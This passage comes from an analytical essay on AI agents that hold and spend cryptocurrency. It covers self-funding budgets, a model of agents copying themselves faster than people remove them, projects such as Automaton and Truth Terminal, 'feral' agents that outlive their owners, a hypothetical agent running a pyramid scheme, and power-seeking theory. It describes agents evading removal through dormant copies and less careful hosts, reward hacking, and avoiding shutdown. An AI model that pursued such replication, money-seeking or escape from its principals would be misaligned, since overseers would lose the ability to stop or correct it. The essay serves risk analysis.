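"Expected" here means the average over many similar days. Inference is the cost of running the AI model. Qu and colleagues cite an operating cost of about one dollar an hour, which the company MiniMax reported for one of its models, so an agent that works around the clock might spend $24 a day on inference. The other amounts in this budget are invented for illustration:

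| Cost | What it pays for | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 24 hours of an AI model at $1 an hour | $24.00 |
| Tools | Market data, web searches and other paid services | $3.00 |
| Cloud | A rented server and storage | $2.00 |
| Transactions | 200 blockchain payments at a quarter of a cent each | $0.50 |
| Retries | Work repeated after errors | $4.50 |
| **Total** | | **$34.00** |

Suppose the agent completes ten small jobs a day at $12 each, and customers accept and pay for 30% of them. It earns $36 a day on average, $2 more than it spends. If customers accept only 25%, it earns $30 and loses $4 a day. It breaks even at an acceptance rate of about 28%.

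Transaction fees make up about 1.5% of this budget, so lower fees would hardly affect whether the agent can support itself. The price of the model and the quality of its work matter far more.

An agent that makes a profit on average can still go broke during a bad run. If the agent in the example starts with $100 and each job succeeds or fails independently, it has a little over one chance in five of ever running out of money. If it starts with $300, the chance is below 2%. An agent whose average revenue exactly equals its costs will eventually go broke without outside help, however much it has saved.

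In other ways the condition is too strict. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent could work only when there is profitable work to do, or stick to one narrow line of business. A large gift can also replace earnings for years. But an agent that pays all its bills may have been profitable only because its developer spent unpaid hours setting it up and finding its first customers, and the formula doesn't count those hours.

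### Making copies faster than people remove them

To reach level 3, an agent must survive the loss of its server. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that saves enough to rent another machine, sends its code and settings there, and starts a copy that can earn money and make further copies. The family of copies can then continue after any one of them stops. They give this condition for persistence:

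rate of new working copies > rate of removals

They don't model the process, but a simple birth-and-death model helps show what the condition implies. Suppose each copy produces new copies at an average rate of 0.3 a day and is removed at an average rate of 0.2 a day, regardless of what happens to the others. The expected number of copies then grows exponentially at a rate of 0.1 a day, so after 30 days it has multiplied by e^(0.1 × 30), or about 20.

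Yet a line that starts from one copy will eventually die out with probability two thirds. Call this probability q. Either the copy is removed before it creates a second one, with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4, or a second copy appears first, with probability 0.6. If a second copy appears, both lines must die out, which has probability q × q. So q = 0.4 + 0.6q². This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one is correct because copies appear faster than people remove them.

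The average can grow 20-fold because the surviving lines grow large. After 30 days only about 34% of lines have any copies left, but those lines average about 58 copies each. If a developer starts with ten copies instead of one, the chance that every line dies out falls from about 2/3 to (2/3)^10, or less than 2%. People trying to stop the agent may end a whole line by removing one copy on the first day, but removing one of 58 copies a month later achieves very little.

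The agent also has to pay for its copies. If each new copy needs $50 to get started, an agent with a surplus of $2 a day can afford one every 25 days, or 0.04 a day. At a removal rate of 0.2 a day, its copies would soon die out. Each copy would need a surplus of $15 a day to make 0.3 copies a day. An agent that barely breaks even therefore can't replace copies as fast as they are removed, even if removal is fairly slow, unless it gets money or computing power some other way.

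The model's most unrealistic assumption is that people remove copies one at a time. Copies might all use the same company's AI model, the same hosting company or the same stablecoin, and a single decision could then stop them all. If the chance of such a decision is 1% each day, the line has less than a 3% chance of lasting a year, however fast it grows. The rates would also change as the number of copies grew. Copies would compete for the same jobs, so each would earn less, and a hosting company that learned to recognise one copy could search for the others. But the agents might adapt by moving to less careful hosts or leaving a dormant copy where nobody is looking.

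Who controls the copies' money also affects whether anyone can stop them. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. Each copy could have its own wallet and keep all its earnings, leaving the developer with no profit or control. All the copies could share one wallet with the developer, who could then halt them by withdrawing the money. Or each copy could keep a private wallet for its costs and pay part of its surplus as a tax into a wallet shared with the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear earlier. If so, a person would probably be profiting from the first self-copying agents, though under the tax arrangement that person couldn't stop them by withholding money.

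### Truth Terminal and Automaton

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X, became rich without becoming independent of people. Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand researcher, created it in 2024. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he built it on an openly available Llama model and trained it further through conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* describes how the investor Marc Andreessen asked the bot about its goals and finances, then sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October 2024, a token called Goatseus Maximus appeared in response to the bot's posts. The Daily Dot quotes a widely shared post that valued the token at $150 million, which people easily mistook for the bot's own wealth. The bot's holdings were smaller, but *An AI became a crypto millionaire*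 (Walker, 2025) reports that it did make millions.

Almost none of this depended on the bot selling anything useful. The money came from a gift and from speculation on a token, and Ayrey remained its keeper. The Collective Intelligence Project describes only "limited autonomy" to post on X, and IBM calls the bot semi-autonomous, with Ayrey in an approving role. At $34 a day, Andreessen's gift alone would pay for about four years of operation, but it didn't give Truth Terminal control over its accounts or its computer. Qu and colleagues count it as a partial self-sovereign agent, although by their own scale it seems closer to level 1. The bot's own statements aren't reliable evidence of its independence either. Ayrey told Walker that it had claimed to be sentient, but also to be a forest, a god and Ayrey.

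Automaton was a more deliberate attempt. On 17 February 2026, according to CryptoRank, the developer Sigil Wen announced the first AI that "earns its existence", improves itself and replicates without a human. In the project's documentation, Wen states the rule for each agent: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The agents buy what they need from a service called Conway Cloud, where, according to BestHub's *Automaton*, they can start a server, run an AI model or register a web address, and can pay in stablecoins without a human account. A successful agent can create a child with its own wallet and some starting money, and a child that earns nothing "dies", as MEXC reports.

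More than 18,000 agents registered within days, but an agent doesn't need a customer to register, so the number doesn't measure how many could earn enough to cover their costs. Members of the project's community launched a token named after it, and speculation briefly pushed the token's total value above $11 million.

Some critics objected that Automaton's agents were less independent than Wen claimed. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* compares the project to a robot with an open-source body and a closed-source "vital system". Anyone can copy the agent's program, but agents that use Conway Cloud depend on a service that Wen's team controls. The documentation includes a note from Wen about buying more servers for it. An agent on Conway Cloud could pay every bill and still stop if the service shut down, which is the weakness that Qu and colleagues describe at level 2.

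Buterin objected to the aim itself. He told Wen, "Bro, this is wrong," in an exchange covered by EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. He warned against taking humans out of the feedback loop and argued for AI that gives people more power. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* treats Automaton as a step towards gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control. If the project worked as advertised, the complaint about its closed servers would be much weaker, but these objections would still apply.

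Some agents now look for work by writing to strangers. In September 2026 Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, received an email from an agent "about 12 days old" seeking paid freelance work to fund its use of an AI model. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes hiring an agent after reading about this email. Eight dollars would cover less than six hours of the illustrative budget. Presumably the people who set up such an agent decided that it had to earn its keep and could decide otherwise, even if its appeal makes it seem to be fending for itself.

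### An agent whose rules nobody can change

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes an agent on the Solana blockchain that is permanent in one respect and fragile in others. The agent is a tiny neural network with 416 adjustable numbers, or weights, all calculated from its private key. At each step, a computer outside the blockchain runs the network and produces a mathematical proof that it used the right weights. A program on the blockchain checks the proof and the agent's signature, and rejects the step if someone has substituted a different network.

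In one version of the experiment, the program also charges the agent for each step. Over 168 steps, the agent's balance fell from 12 million to 10.32 million lamports, the smallest unit of Solana's currency. The program rejects further steps once the balance falls to 10 million, so the agent had enough left for 32 more. Suzuki ran the experiment on a test network where the currency has no value. The agent earns nothing and can't choose to spend its balance, because only the program's fixed charge can move the money.

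On 2 August 2026 Suzuki permanently gave up the power to change the blockchain programs. Nobody can now rewrite the rules that govern the agent, but it keeps running only while four things remain true:

- The Solana network keeps operating.
- The agent's balance stays above the minimum.
- The operator's computer keeps producing proofs, and the operator keeps paying the network's fees.
- The holder of a designated key keeps signing the information the agent receives.

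In the experiment, the operator controlled both the computer and the designated key, and so could stop the agent by doing nothing or take it over by copying its private key. In the terms of the IC3 survey, the blockchain program has execution autonomy and the agent doesn't. A headline about an AI agent that nobody can alter would be accurate here but misleading, because the operator is in control.

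Suzuki also explains how a developer could remove these controls one by one. If the agent could earn money and spend it with its own key, its funder would no longer decide how long it lasts. If sealed hardware held the key, or several operators shared it, the lone operator could no longer stop or seize the agent. A committee could replace the single holder of the designated key. If the agent could also derive new keys for its offspring, it could reproduce. Each change might look like a sensible improvement to a prototype, but together they could produce a self-funding, self-copying agent that no single operator could halt. Suzuki argues that before developers add earning and replication, they should build a way for a group to pause the agent by vote.

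### Agents that outlive their principals

An agent may also become independent because the person meant to control it is gone. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes an agent that keeps trading after its owner dies. The owner might instead lose the keys, or might be an organisation whose members have stopped voting. The blockchain does not record the change, because a dead person's wallet looks the same as an inactive one. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral", by analogy with domestic animals that have gone wild. No one watches or corrects a feral agent, so they expect its behaviour to drift as its memory grows, its model changes and the market rewards whatever brings in money.

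In their account, an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but can't die, and anyone can revive it decades later by sending it money. This is true of a smart contract but only partly true of an AI agent. A large AI model normally runs on ordinary servers, and a hosting company may erase a customer's files when the bills go unpaid. Someone must have kept the agent's program, memory and key, and a computer must detect the payment and restart the agent. In Suzuki's experiment, a stranger's money would restore only the balance, and the agent would still need someone to run its computer and sign its inputs.

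Hu and Fangting base their scenario on Spore.fun, a real project launched in 2024. Its agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay for their operation, and create successors. Sealed hardware protects their keys. Some lines of agents survived and others died out. The project shows that developers are willing to build such agents, but not that the agents can support themselves for long. Qu and colleagues note that most systems of this kind depend on a single source of income, usually joke tokens, and that a change in one platform's policy could end that income.

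An agent needs much less to outlive its principal than to reach the higher levels of self-sovereignty. It needs only enough income or savings to pay its bills and a host that has no reason to look closely. It doesn't have to copy itself or evade anyone. A hosting company could still shut it down, and an issuer could still freeze its stablecoins, but they would no longer have the principal, the person most likely to notice a problem, to alert them.

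To explore a remedy, Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. They also looked for ways to defeat it. A thief could forge proof that a living owner had died and claim the owner's agents. An heir who would automatically receive a valuable agent would have a reason to want its owner dead. An agent could also inherit itself by inventing a human owner and hiring people to pass the identity checks. Even without these problems, the standard would bind only developers who chose to follow it.

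A developer could instead give the agent a spending permission that expires unless its principal renews it. If the principal died, the agent would soon be unable to pay for its server. This works only if the agent has no other money, so it wouldn't restrain an agent that already held its own private key.

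## What is lost when no institution can block a payment

Bank payments pass through several control points, where a person or institution can see, refuse, freeze or reverse them. A bank checks its customers' identities and can hold a transfer that looks suspicious, for instance when an elderly customer suddenly sends their savings to a stranger. It can freeze an account if it suspects fraud or a court orders it to, and it can often recover a payment made by mistake.

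Banks use these powers imperfectly. OneCoin, a fraud of the 2010s, sold a digital currency whose blockchain was a fake run by the company, and many victims paid by bank transfer. *Forsage* (Kell, Yousaf and colleagues, 2021) puts the victims' investment at more than $19 billion, while US prosecutors have given a figure nearer $4 billion. A fair comparison with blockchains should start from the payments that banks stop in practice.

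The second premise of the case for alarm is that no institution can reliably block or recover some of the money AI systems can hold. Marino and Juels base their argument on four properties of blockchains:

- Sovereignty: no company or government runs the network, so nobody can stop the holder of a private key from making payments or using smart contracts.
- Immutability: once the network has accepted a payment or a program, nobody can erase or alter it.
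- Pseudonymity: the ledger identifies people by their addresses and doesn't record their names.
- Trustless transactions: a smart contract carries out a bargain automatically, so strangers can deal with each other without trust and without a court to fall back on.

They expect these properties to produce three forms of harm. Sovereignty and immutability lead to "autonomy", where people may be unable to prevent or undo what an agent does with its money. Even an agent that its principal could switch off at any moment can cause this harm, because the payments it has already made will stand. Pseudonymity leads to "anonymity", where nobody can connect harmful activity to a particular agent, or even tell that an AI system is involved. Trustless transactions lead to "automaticity", where an agent can easily attract collaborators and suppliers because its contracts pay them automatically.

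Marino and Juels illustrate all three with an agent that launches a pyramid scheme after someone tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings. A careless instruction and a poor grasp of what its principal would tolerate are enough for the agent to do this without malice. The example is hypothetical, but people have run such a scheme, called Forsage, which Juels helped study.

### Starting the scheme

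To run a pyramid scheme through a bank, the agent would need an account in the name of a person or company. The bank would ask what the business did. Even if the bank accepted the answer, it might notice hundreds of strangers paying in and most of the money going straight out to other customers. It could then hold the payments while it investigated.

In practice, sovereignty means that the agent can create an address on a blockchain, pay a network fee and publish a program that then accepts money from anyone. Forsage's founders used a blockchain in the same way when they put their contract on Ethereum on 31 January 2020. A new member paid at least 0.05 ether, Ethereum's currency, and the contract immediately passed the money to earlier members. In one half of the scheme, a member had to recruit three others to recover the price of a place. Each further place cost twice as much as the last,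 and all twelve together cost 102.375 ether.

Most members of such a scheme have to lose money. If each member above the newest row recruits exactly three people, a scheme with ten rows has 29,524 members. Two thirds of them, or 19,683, are in the newest row and haven't recruited anyone yet. In practice, the share who lost was even larger. By January 2021, people had sent 721,000 ether, then worth about $226 million, through the contract. Kell and colleagues calculated that more than 88% of members had lost money, while the contract's owner had received over 5,000 ether.

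Nobody could refuse these payments at the contract. But most victims of cryptocurrency scams start with money in a bank and have to buy coins at an exchange. Kell and colleagues suggest that access to exchanges may be the most fragile part of a scheme like Forsage. An exchange could refuse to send a customer's coins to the contract, and a bank could question the customer's transfer to the exchange. Exchanges and banks can therefore protect many victims without any power over the agent.

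This protection has gaps. A customer can withdraw coins to their own wallet and pay the contract from there, so the exchange sees only a transfer to the customer's address. Exchanges may also be reluctant to act. An investigator at one large exchange told Kell and colleagues that it would be unjust to hold a user's funds without a request from the police or a court. If the scheme recruited other AI agents that already had digital money, they would not need an exchange.

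An agent's sovereignty also depends on the network it uses. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes how a failure at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 took down Coinbase, Robinhood and several other platforms within minutes, while Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running. An agent that relied on one of those platforms for its wallet might have been unable to pay anyone, but an agent with its own key and a working server could have kept paying. Marino and Juels's argument applies best to Bitcoin and Ethereum, which no single company runs, and less well to Coinbase's network, Base.

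### Trying to undo it

Suppose people discover the fraud after a month. A bank could close the account and hold whatever was left for the victims, and those who had paid by card could ask for their money back. On a blockchain, the agent's principal could switch the agent off, but the contract would keep accepting money. Marino and Juels call this a "long tail" of harm, and point out that a contract with an accidental fault can have one too. Immutability also worsens ordinary errors, such as a payment to the wrong address.

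Forsage shows how little an official order can do to a smart contract. The Philippine securities regulator warned about the scheme in the summer of 2020 and ordered it to stop in September. Its operators replied that they were "outside the Commission's jurisdiction". Montana issued a similar order in March 2021. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) alleged that the defendants in its case kept promoting the scheme after both orders. In 2021 Kell and colleagues found the contract still active, and its creators had launched further versions, some on other blockchains.

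A court would also have found almost nothing in the contract to seize, because the program had already sent each payment on to other members. Promoters used both this and the contract's immutability, which protected the scheme from regulators, to sell it. Among the ten most viewed English-language videos about Forsage, four included the claim that the scheme was safe because the contract stored no funds, and four included the claim that no one could stop it.

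Still, a contract can't recruit anyone by itself. Forsage depended on a website, online videos and social media groups, which the companies hosting them could have removed. A pyramid scheme that nobody hears about stops taking money, even if its program stays on the blockchain forever. A contract that keeps running is a bigger concern when it needs no publicity, for example if other programs use it automatically and nobody has noticed that it contains a mistake.

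Marino and Juels acknowledge that blockchains are not perfectly immutable. In June 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, and diverted ether worth about $50 million at the time. In July most of the network's participants adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. This left the record of the theft in place but changed the balances, so the thief lost the money on the main network.

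The rescue depended on unusual circumstances. The fund's rules made the thief wait several weeks before withdrawing the ether, which gave participants time to debate a response. The theft was also large enough to threaten confidence in the whole network. Even so, a minority rejected the change and continued the old ledger as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. The Forsage members who lost money lost 305,785 ether in total, but the network made no such change for them. Their money had already spread among many other members, so there was no single sum to return. A small fraud by an agent would be even less likely to prompt a rescue.

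Developers can also write a contract that a trusted person can pause or correct. They would have to include this ability before putting the contract on the blockchain, and an agent that writes its own contract might leave it out.

### Finding out who did it

A bank that discovers a fraud can look up the account holder, but a blockchain ledger shows only an address, which doesn't reveal whether a person or a machine controls it. Marino and Juels worry that investigators will be unable to connect a pyramid scheme with the AI agent that wrote it, so the agent may go on to create others. If an AI system made money by ordinary trading, investigators might not notice anything unusual.

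However, a public ledger is very easy to search. Kell and colleagues downloaded the whole of Ethereum's record up to 14 January 2021 and found 3,266,722 transactions with the Forsage contract, from which they could calculate what every address had paid in and received. They believe theirs was the first precise account of gains and losses in any large pyramid scheme, online or offline. An outsider could not have done this with bank records, which are private and divided among many banks. The researchers also used a commercial tool that connects addresses to known companies and people.

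Prosecutors have used the same transparency. Blockchain analysis showed that more than half of the investors in Forsage's Ethereum program never received a payout, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Vladimir Okhotnikov et al*. In February 2023, a grand jury indicted the four alleged founders for conspiracy to commit wire fraud in a scheme that prosecutors say took in about $340 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon's *Ukrainian National Extradited from Thailand to Face Conspiracy Charges* reports that one of them, Olena Oblamska, pleaded not guilty after her extradition in May 2026. The court later moved the trial to 10 November 2026. The other three were still at large in May, according to The Block's *Alleged Forsage co-founder extradited from Thailand, pleads not guilty* (2026).

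The case suggests that a blockchain doesn't give criminals reliable anonymity. But the indictment came three years after the contract went live, and the extradition more than six. Tracing helped the authorities find suspects but didn't stop the contract from taking people's money in the meantime. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about reputation systems for agents, which record bad behaviour only after the damage is done.

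If an AI agent had created Forsage, the trail might lead to the person who first put money in its wallet. Investigators could question that person, who could switch the agent off. The trail would be much less useful if the agent had outlived its principal, or if its principal had been careful to hide. The agent's own expenses might then be the best lead. An agent that pays for its server with digital money leaves a record of the payments, and investigators who recognise the hosting company's address can ask the company to shut the server down.

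Mixers can break the trail of payments, as can currencies such as Zcash that can hide a payment's details. Scammers also exchange one currency for another to confuse investigators. Even when the trail is complete, it is hard to tell agents' payments from people's, so researchers can't measure how much damage agents are doing.

People also can't always tell what a public program does. Forsage's promoters pointed to its published code as proof of honesty, but Kell and colleagues found the code too confusing to understand just by reading it. They built a simulator, and the analysis took a professional engineer weeks. A later Forsage contract, xGold, came without readable source code. Prosecutors allege that its Ethereum version secretly sent investors' money to the founders. AI tools can help spot fraudulent contracts, but Allen and colleagues say the existing methods work best in controlled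 settings with plenty of examples to learn from.

### Freezing what the agent holds

If investigators find the agent's address while the proceeds are still there, the issuer could freeze any stablecoins, but no company has that power over bitcoin or ether. Allen and colleagues note that Circle, which issues USDC, and its rival Tether already freeze stablecoins in response to sanctions.

Marino and Juels answer that criminals increasingly use stablecoins to launder money even though issuers can freeze the tokens, so freezing must often come too late or not at all. Somebody has to notice the crime, identify the address and persuade the issuer to act before the agent sends the tokens elsewhere, which takes only seconds. A freeze also doesn't give the victims their money back. The issuer or a court has to take a further step to do that.

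Agents might also keep most of their savings in a currency that nobody can freeze. Wu describes an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that favours bitcoin, which gave 36 advanced language models open-ended decisions about money in 9,000 scenarios. The models chose stablecoins in 53% of answers about payments and bitcoin in 79% of answers about long-term savings. The prompts didn't suggest any currency, but the scenarios were hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence of what an agent would do with real money in its own wallet. If agents did behave this way, institutions could freeze their spending money but not most of their savings.

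### Hiring strangers with the proceeds

In the last part of Marino and Juels's example, the agent uses its profits to fund a second contract that offers a reward for serious crimes. Normally neither side of such a bargain could trust the other, and neither could sue. The smart contract solves this by holding the reward and paying it automatically once the conditions are met. The person who takes up the offer doesn't have to know that the agent is an AI system, and the offer could remain open after somebody shuts the agent down. A bank could refuse to handle the reward if it knew what the money was for.

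The contract is vulnerable because somebody has to report to it whether the crime has happened. Allen and colleagues consider using an AI model to judge the evidence. The model's operator then becomes a control point, because the operator can have it refuse requests that appear to support a crime. The model would need to see the contract behind each request, since a question about a news story may look innocent by itself. Even then, it would miss some criminal requests and refuse some harmless ones. Somebody could also remove the control point by setting up a service that answered every question.

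Marino and Juels also apply the argument to honest suppliers, such as a company that rents out computing power through a smart contract without knowing who its customers are. The contract matters less here than they suggest, because the company can ask any customer to pay in advance, by card or bank transfer if necessary, and sellers on x402 already get paid before they deliver. The contract also can't check whether the rented computer works properly, so the buyer still has to trust the seller. An agent appeals to such a supplier mostly because its payment is final and requires no questions. Trustless contracts add the most when the bargain is illegal, because the parties have no other way to enforce it.

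### Which losses come from the currency

An agent can also spend bank money without supervision. If it makes three payments a second and overpays by a dollar each time because it has misread a price, it wastes $10,800 in an hour, whether the money comes from a bank account or a blockchain address. The loss comes from fast automated payment without approval, and a spending limit would help in either case. Wu reports that most agents that trade on blockchains have preset limits.

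Like blockchain payments, transfers through FedNow, the US central bank's instant payment system, are final once they go through. But the recipient of a FedNow transfer has an account at a bank, which knows who they are and can freeze the money if a court orders it, while the recipient of a blockchain payment may have only a cryptographic key. A recipient who keeps their coins at an exchange is nearly as exposed to a court order as a bank customer, so whether victims can recover their money depends on how the recipient holds it as well as on how the agent does.

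The main arrangements compare as follows:

| | Bank money | Digital money in a company's wallet | Stablecoin, agent has the only key | Bitcoin, agent has the only key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person approve each payment? | Only if the principal requires it | Only if the principal requires it | Only if the agent's software requires it | Only if the agent's software requires it |
| Who knows the payer's identity? | The bank | Usually the wallet company | Possibly nobody | Possibly nobody |
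| Who can block payments or freeze the balance? | The bank | The wallet company, and the issuer if it is a stablecoin | The issuer | Nobody |
| Can anyone reverse a completed payment? | Often | Not without the recipient or a company that holds the money | Not without the recipient or a company that holds the money | Not without the recipient or a company that holds the money |

Any fast automated payment therefore carries the risk that no human has approved it, and banning cryptocurrency wouldn't remove that risk. Two other risks do come from blockchain money itself, whoever holds the key. Payments can't be reliably reversed, and someone could publish a harmful program that nobody can delete. A wallet company can refuse to sign the transaction that publishes an agent's pyramid scheme, but if it signs without noticing, it can't withdraw the program afterwards.

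Self-custody removes the company that would otherwise know the customer and could refuse a payment. For bitcoin and ether, this leaves nobody who can block a payment or freeze the balance, so the second premise is almost entirely true of them. It is only partly true of stablecoins, because the issuer can still freeze a balance if someone alerts it in time. Nearly all the money in Hodge's count of x402 payments was USDC, so the issuer could currently freeze most of what agents are known to spend this way. That could change quickly, because an agent that holds its own key can exchange USDC for ether in a single transaction.

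## Why an AI system might seek money and what it could buy

An agent that spends ten cents a day on market data does little harm with its money, even if nobody can block its payments. The case for alarm therefore has a third premise, that some AI systems will seek money for ends their principals did not set. An agent could seek money because its principal orders it to, because its training rewards it for doing so, or because money helps with some other goal.

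### Orders and training

AI agents are already commonly told to earn money. Automaton's agents have to pay their own costs or stop running, and the agent in Marino and Juels's pyramid scheme was following an instruction to increase its holdings. In these cases the principal chose the goal, so the danger lies in how the agent pursues it. An instruction to raise $1,000 leaves out nearly everything a human employee would take for granted, such as not defrauding pensioners. Marino and Juels expect cryptocurrency to become a frequent target of reward hacking, in which a system reaches its objective by a shortcut that its developers overlooked. Digital money is a shortcut to many objectives because an agent can use it to buy goods and services or hire help.

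Training could also produce an agent that seeks money without being told to. Developers often train agents by scoring their attempts at tasks and reinforcing whatever led to high scores. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys. The keys had no other use, but the agent picked up the goal of collecting them, and where keys were plentiful it ignored the chests. Similarly, an agent trained in a simulated business, where it scored well whenever its balance rose, might keep raising the balance even when the task called for spending money.

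Thorstad doubts that such examples from simple game-playing programs apply to language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can readily explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence of moral understanding, but a chat answer doesn't show what an agent would do after hours of work with real tools. Developers could test directly whether an agent stops earning money once it has enough.

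An AI system might also start seeking resources during a long task that began with a harmless request. *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* describes a fictional scenario in which a user keeps a model searching for facts in a loop for weeks. The model tends to continue the pattern of its own earlier output, so gathering information eventually overrides its safety training. It then tries to get more computing power only to gather information faster, although nobody has told it to do so or rewarded it for doing so.

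### Money as a means to almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. Its best-known early statement came from Omohundro, whose *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm unless its designers are careful. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves, and it would win more often if it could buy chess books and hire tutors. Getting money therefore becomes one of its aims, and nothing in its goal counts against robbing a bank. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects systems to act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

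Bostrom (2012) generalized this in *The Superintelligent Will*. Some intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, reasoning better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom also argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). If that is right, greater intelligence wouldn't by itself make a system scrupulous about how it gets money.

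Bostrom mainly considers a superintelligence with advanced technology and no serious rivals, which could gather matter and energy directly. Such a system would have little need for money, which is useful only while other people own things and can refuse to hand them over. Bostrom also says that agents without easy ways to acquire resources, or to turn them into something useful, may often find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort. The same may be true of agents that compete with others of similar power. An AI agent with a wallet in today's economy is in this position, so whether it has reason to accumulate money depends on factors such as prices, wages and competition.

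The argument also assumes that the system is a maximiser, meaning that it behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the action with the highest utility on average. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explains why advanced systems might become maximisers. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles, and others can exploit such inconsistencies for profit. A system that can rewrite itself would have a reason to find and remove them. But Bostrom points out that removing them takes effort, and that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever exploiter loses little by staying inconsistent. Current AI agents learn from human writing and from scored tasks, and neither process guarantees a single consistent set of preferences.

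### What the mathematics proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the informal argument with theorems. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward. An optimal agent takes the route with the largest total reward, where a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. As Thorstad sets out their definition, the power an agent has in state s is

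Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the largest total reward available from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many different goals, which is roughly what money provides.

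A small example shows how the theorems work. Suppose an agent can either shut down, ending in state A, or keep running and settle permanently in state B or C. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. The highest reward falls on B or C in four of them, so an agent that cares about the long run avoids shutdown in two thirds of cases. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Roughly, if one choice leads to a set of options that includes a relabelled copy of the options behind another choice, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. Turner and Tadepalli later strengthened the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In one simple environment, they raised the guaranteed share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown from a half to three quarters.

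These theorems are about keeping options open. Thorstad says that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, which is the step that matters most for whether an AI system would seek money.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines a maximiser whose goals we know nothing about and asks which choices it would probably make. Money, energy and computing power count as all-purpose resources that help an agent pursue any end, so Tarsney's proofs somewhat support the claim that agents will seek them. Tarsney concedes that this takes "quite a bit of idealization", because few real resources help with every end and most choices involve giving something up.

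Tarsney also proves that no single measure of power can rank every pair of options while predicting what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a one-in-three chance of each of the others. Another kind lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one in two, leaving a one-in-six chance of each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first kind, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that only wants to reach one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a one-in-two chance of success instead of one in three. Whether an agent would prefer a safe income or a long shot at a fortune therefore depends on its goals, and the theory can't predict the choice when those goals are unknown.

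The prediction that an agent will seek power is much stronger when the agent has a realistic chance of gaining near-total power, because such power would serve almost any goal. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be of relatively little use for understanding agents in a world like the present one, where many parties hold power and pursuing it carries great risks. An agent earning money in a competitive market is in this situation, at least until it becomes rich enough to dominate the market.

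Thorstad objects to counting reward functions. His thought experiment replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that agents will tend to prefer it to staying in the world. Developers could then easily make agents harmless by adding a Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. Counting what money can buy has the same problem, since a wallet that can buy a thousand brands of tea offers very little to an agent whose goal has nothing to do with tea.

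A related complaint is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar give a partial answer. Training determines how an agent should act in the situations it covers, but several goals may fit that training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. If the swap doesn't change any reward the agent received in training, its developers can't tell from the training data which of the two goals it learned. The goal that avoids shutdown can also offer far more reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100, compared with 1 for a state that the agent can visit only once.

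This makes the shuffled goals more relevant, because the agent could have acquired them. The result applies only to situations that training left open. It suggests that developers who want agents to handle money modestly should include leftover budgets, spending limits and chances to earn too much in the training.

### When more money isn't worth having

An agent that would benefit from money may still have good reasons not to pursue it. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The argument for catastrophe needs agents that would pursue power so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. Wanting a monthly salary, as Thorstad does, falls far short of that. This objection is strong against Omohundro's chess robot, which cares only about chess. It is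 weaker against the concern that an agent with mostly decent values might still take computing power that nobody had offered it.

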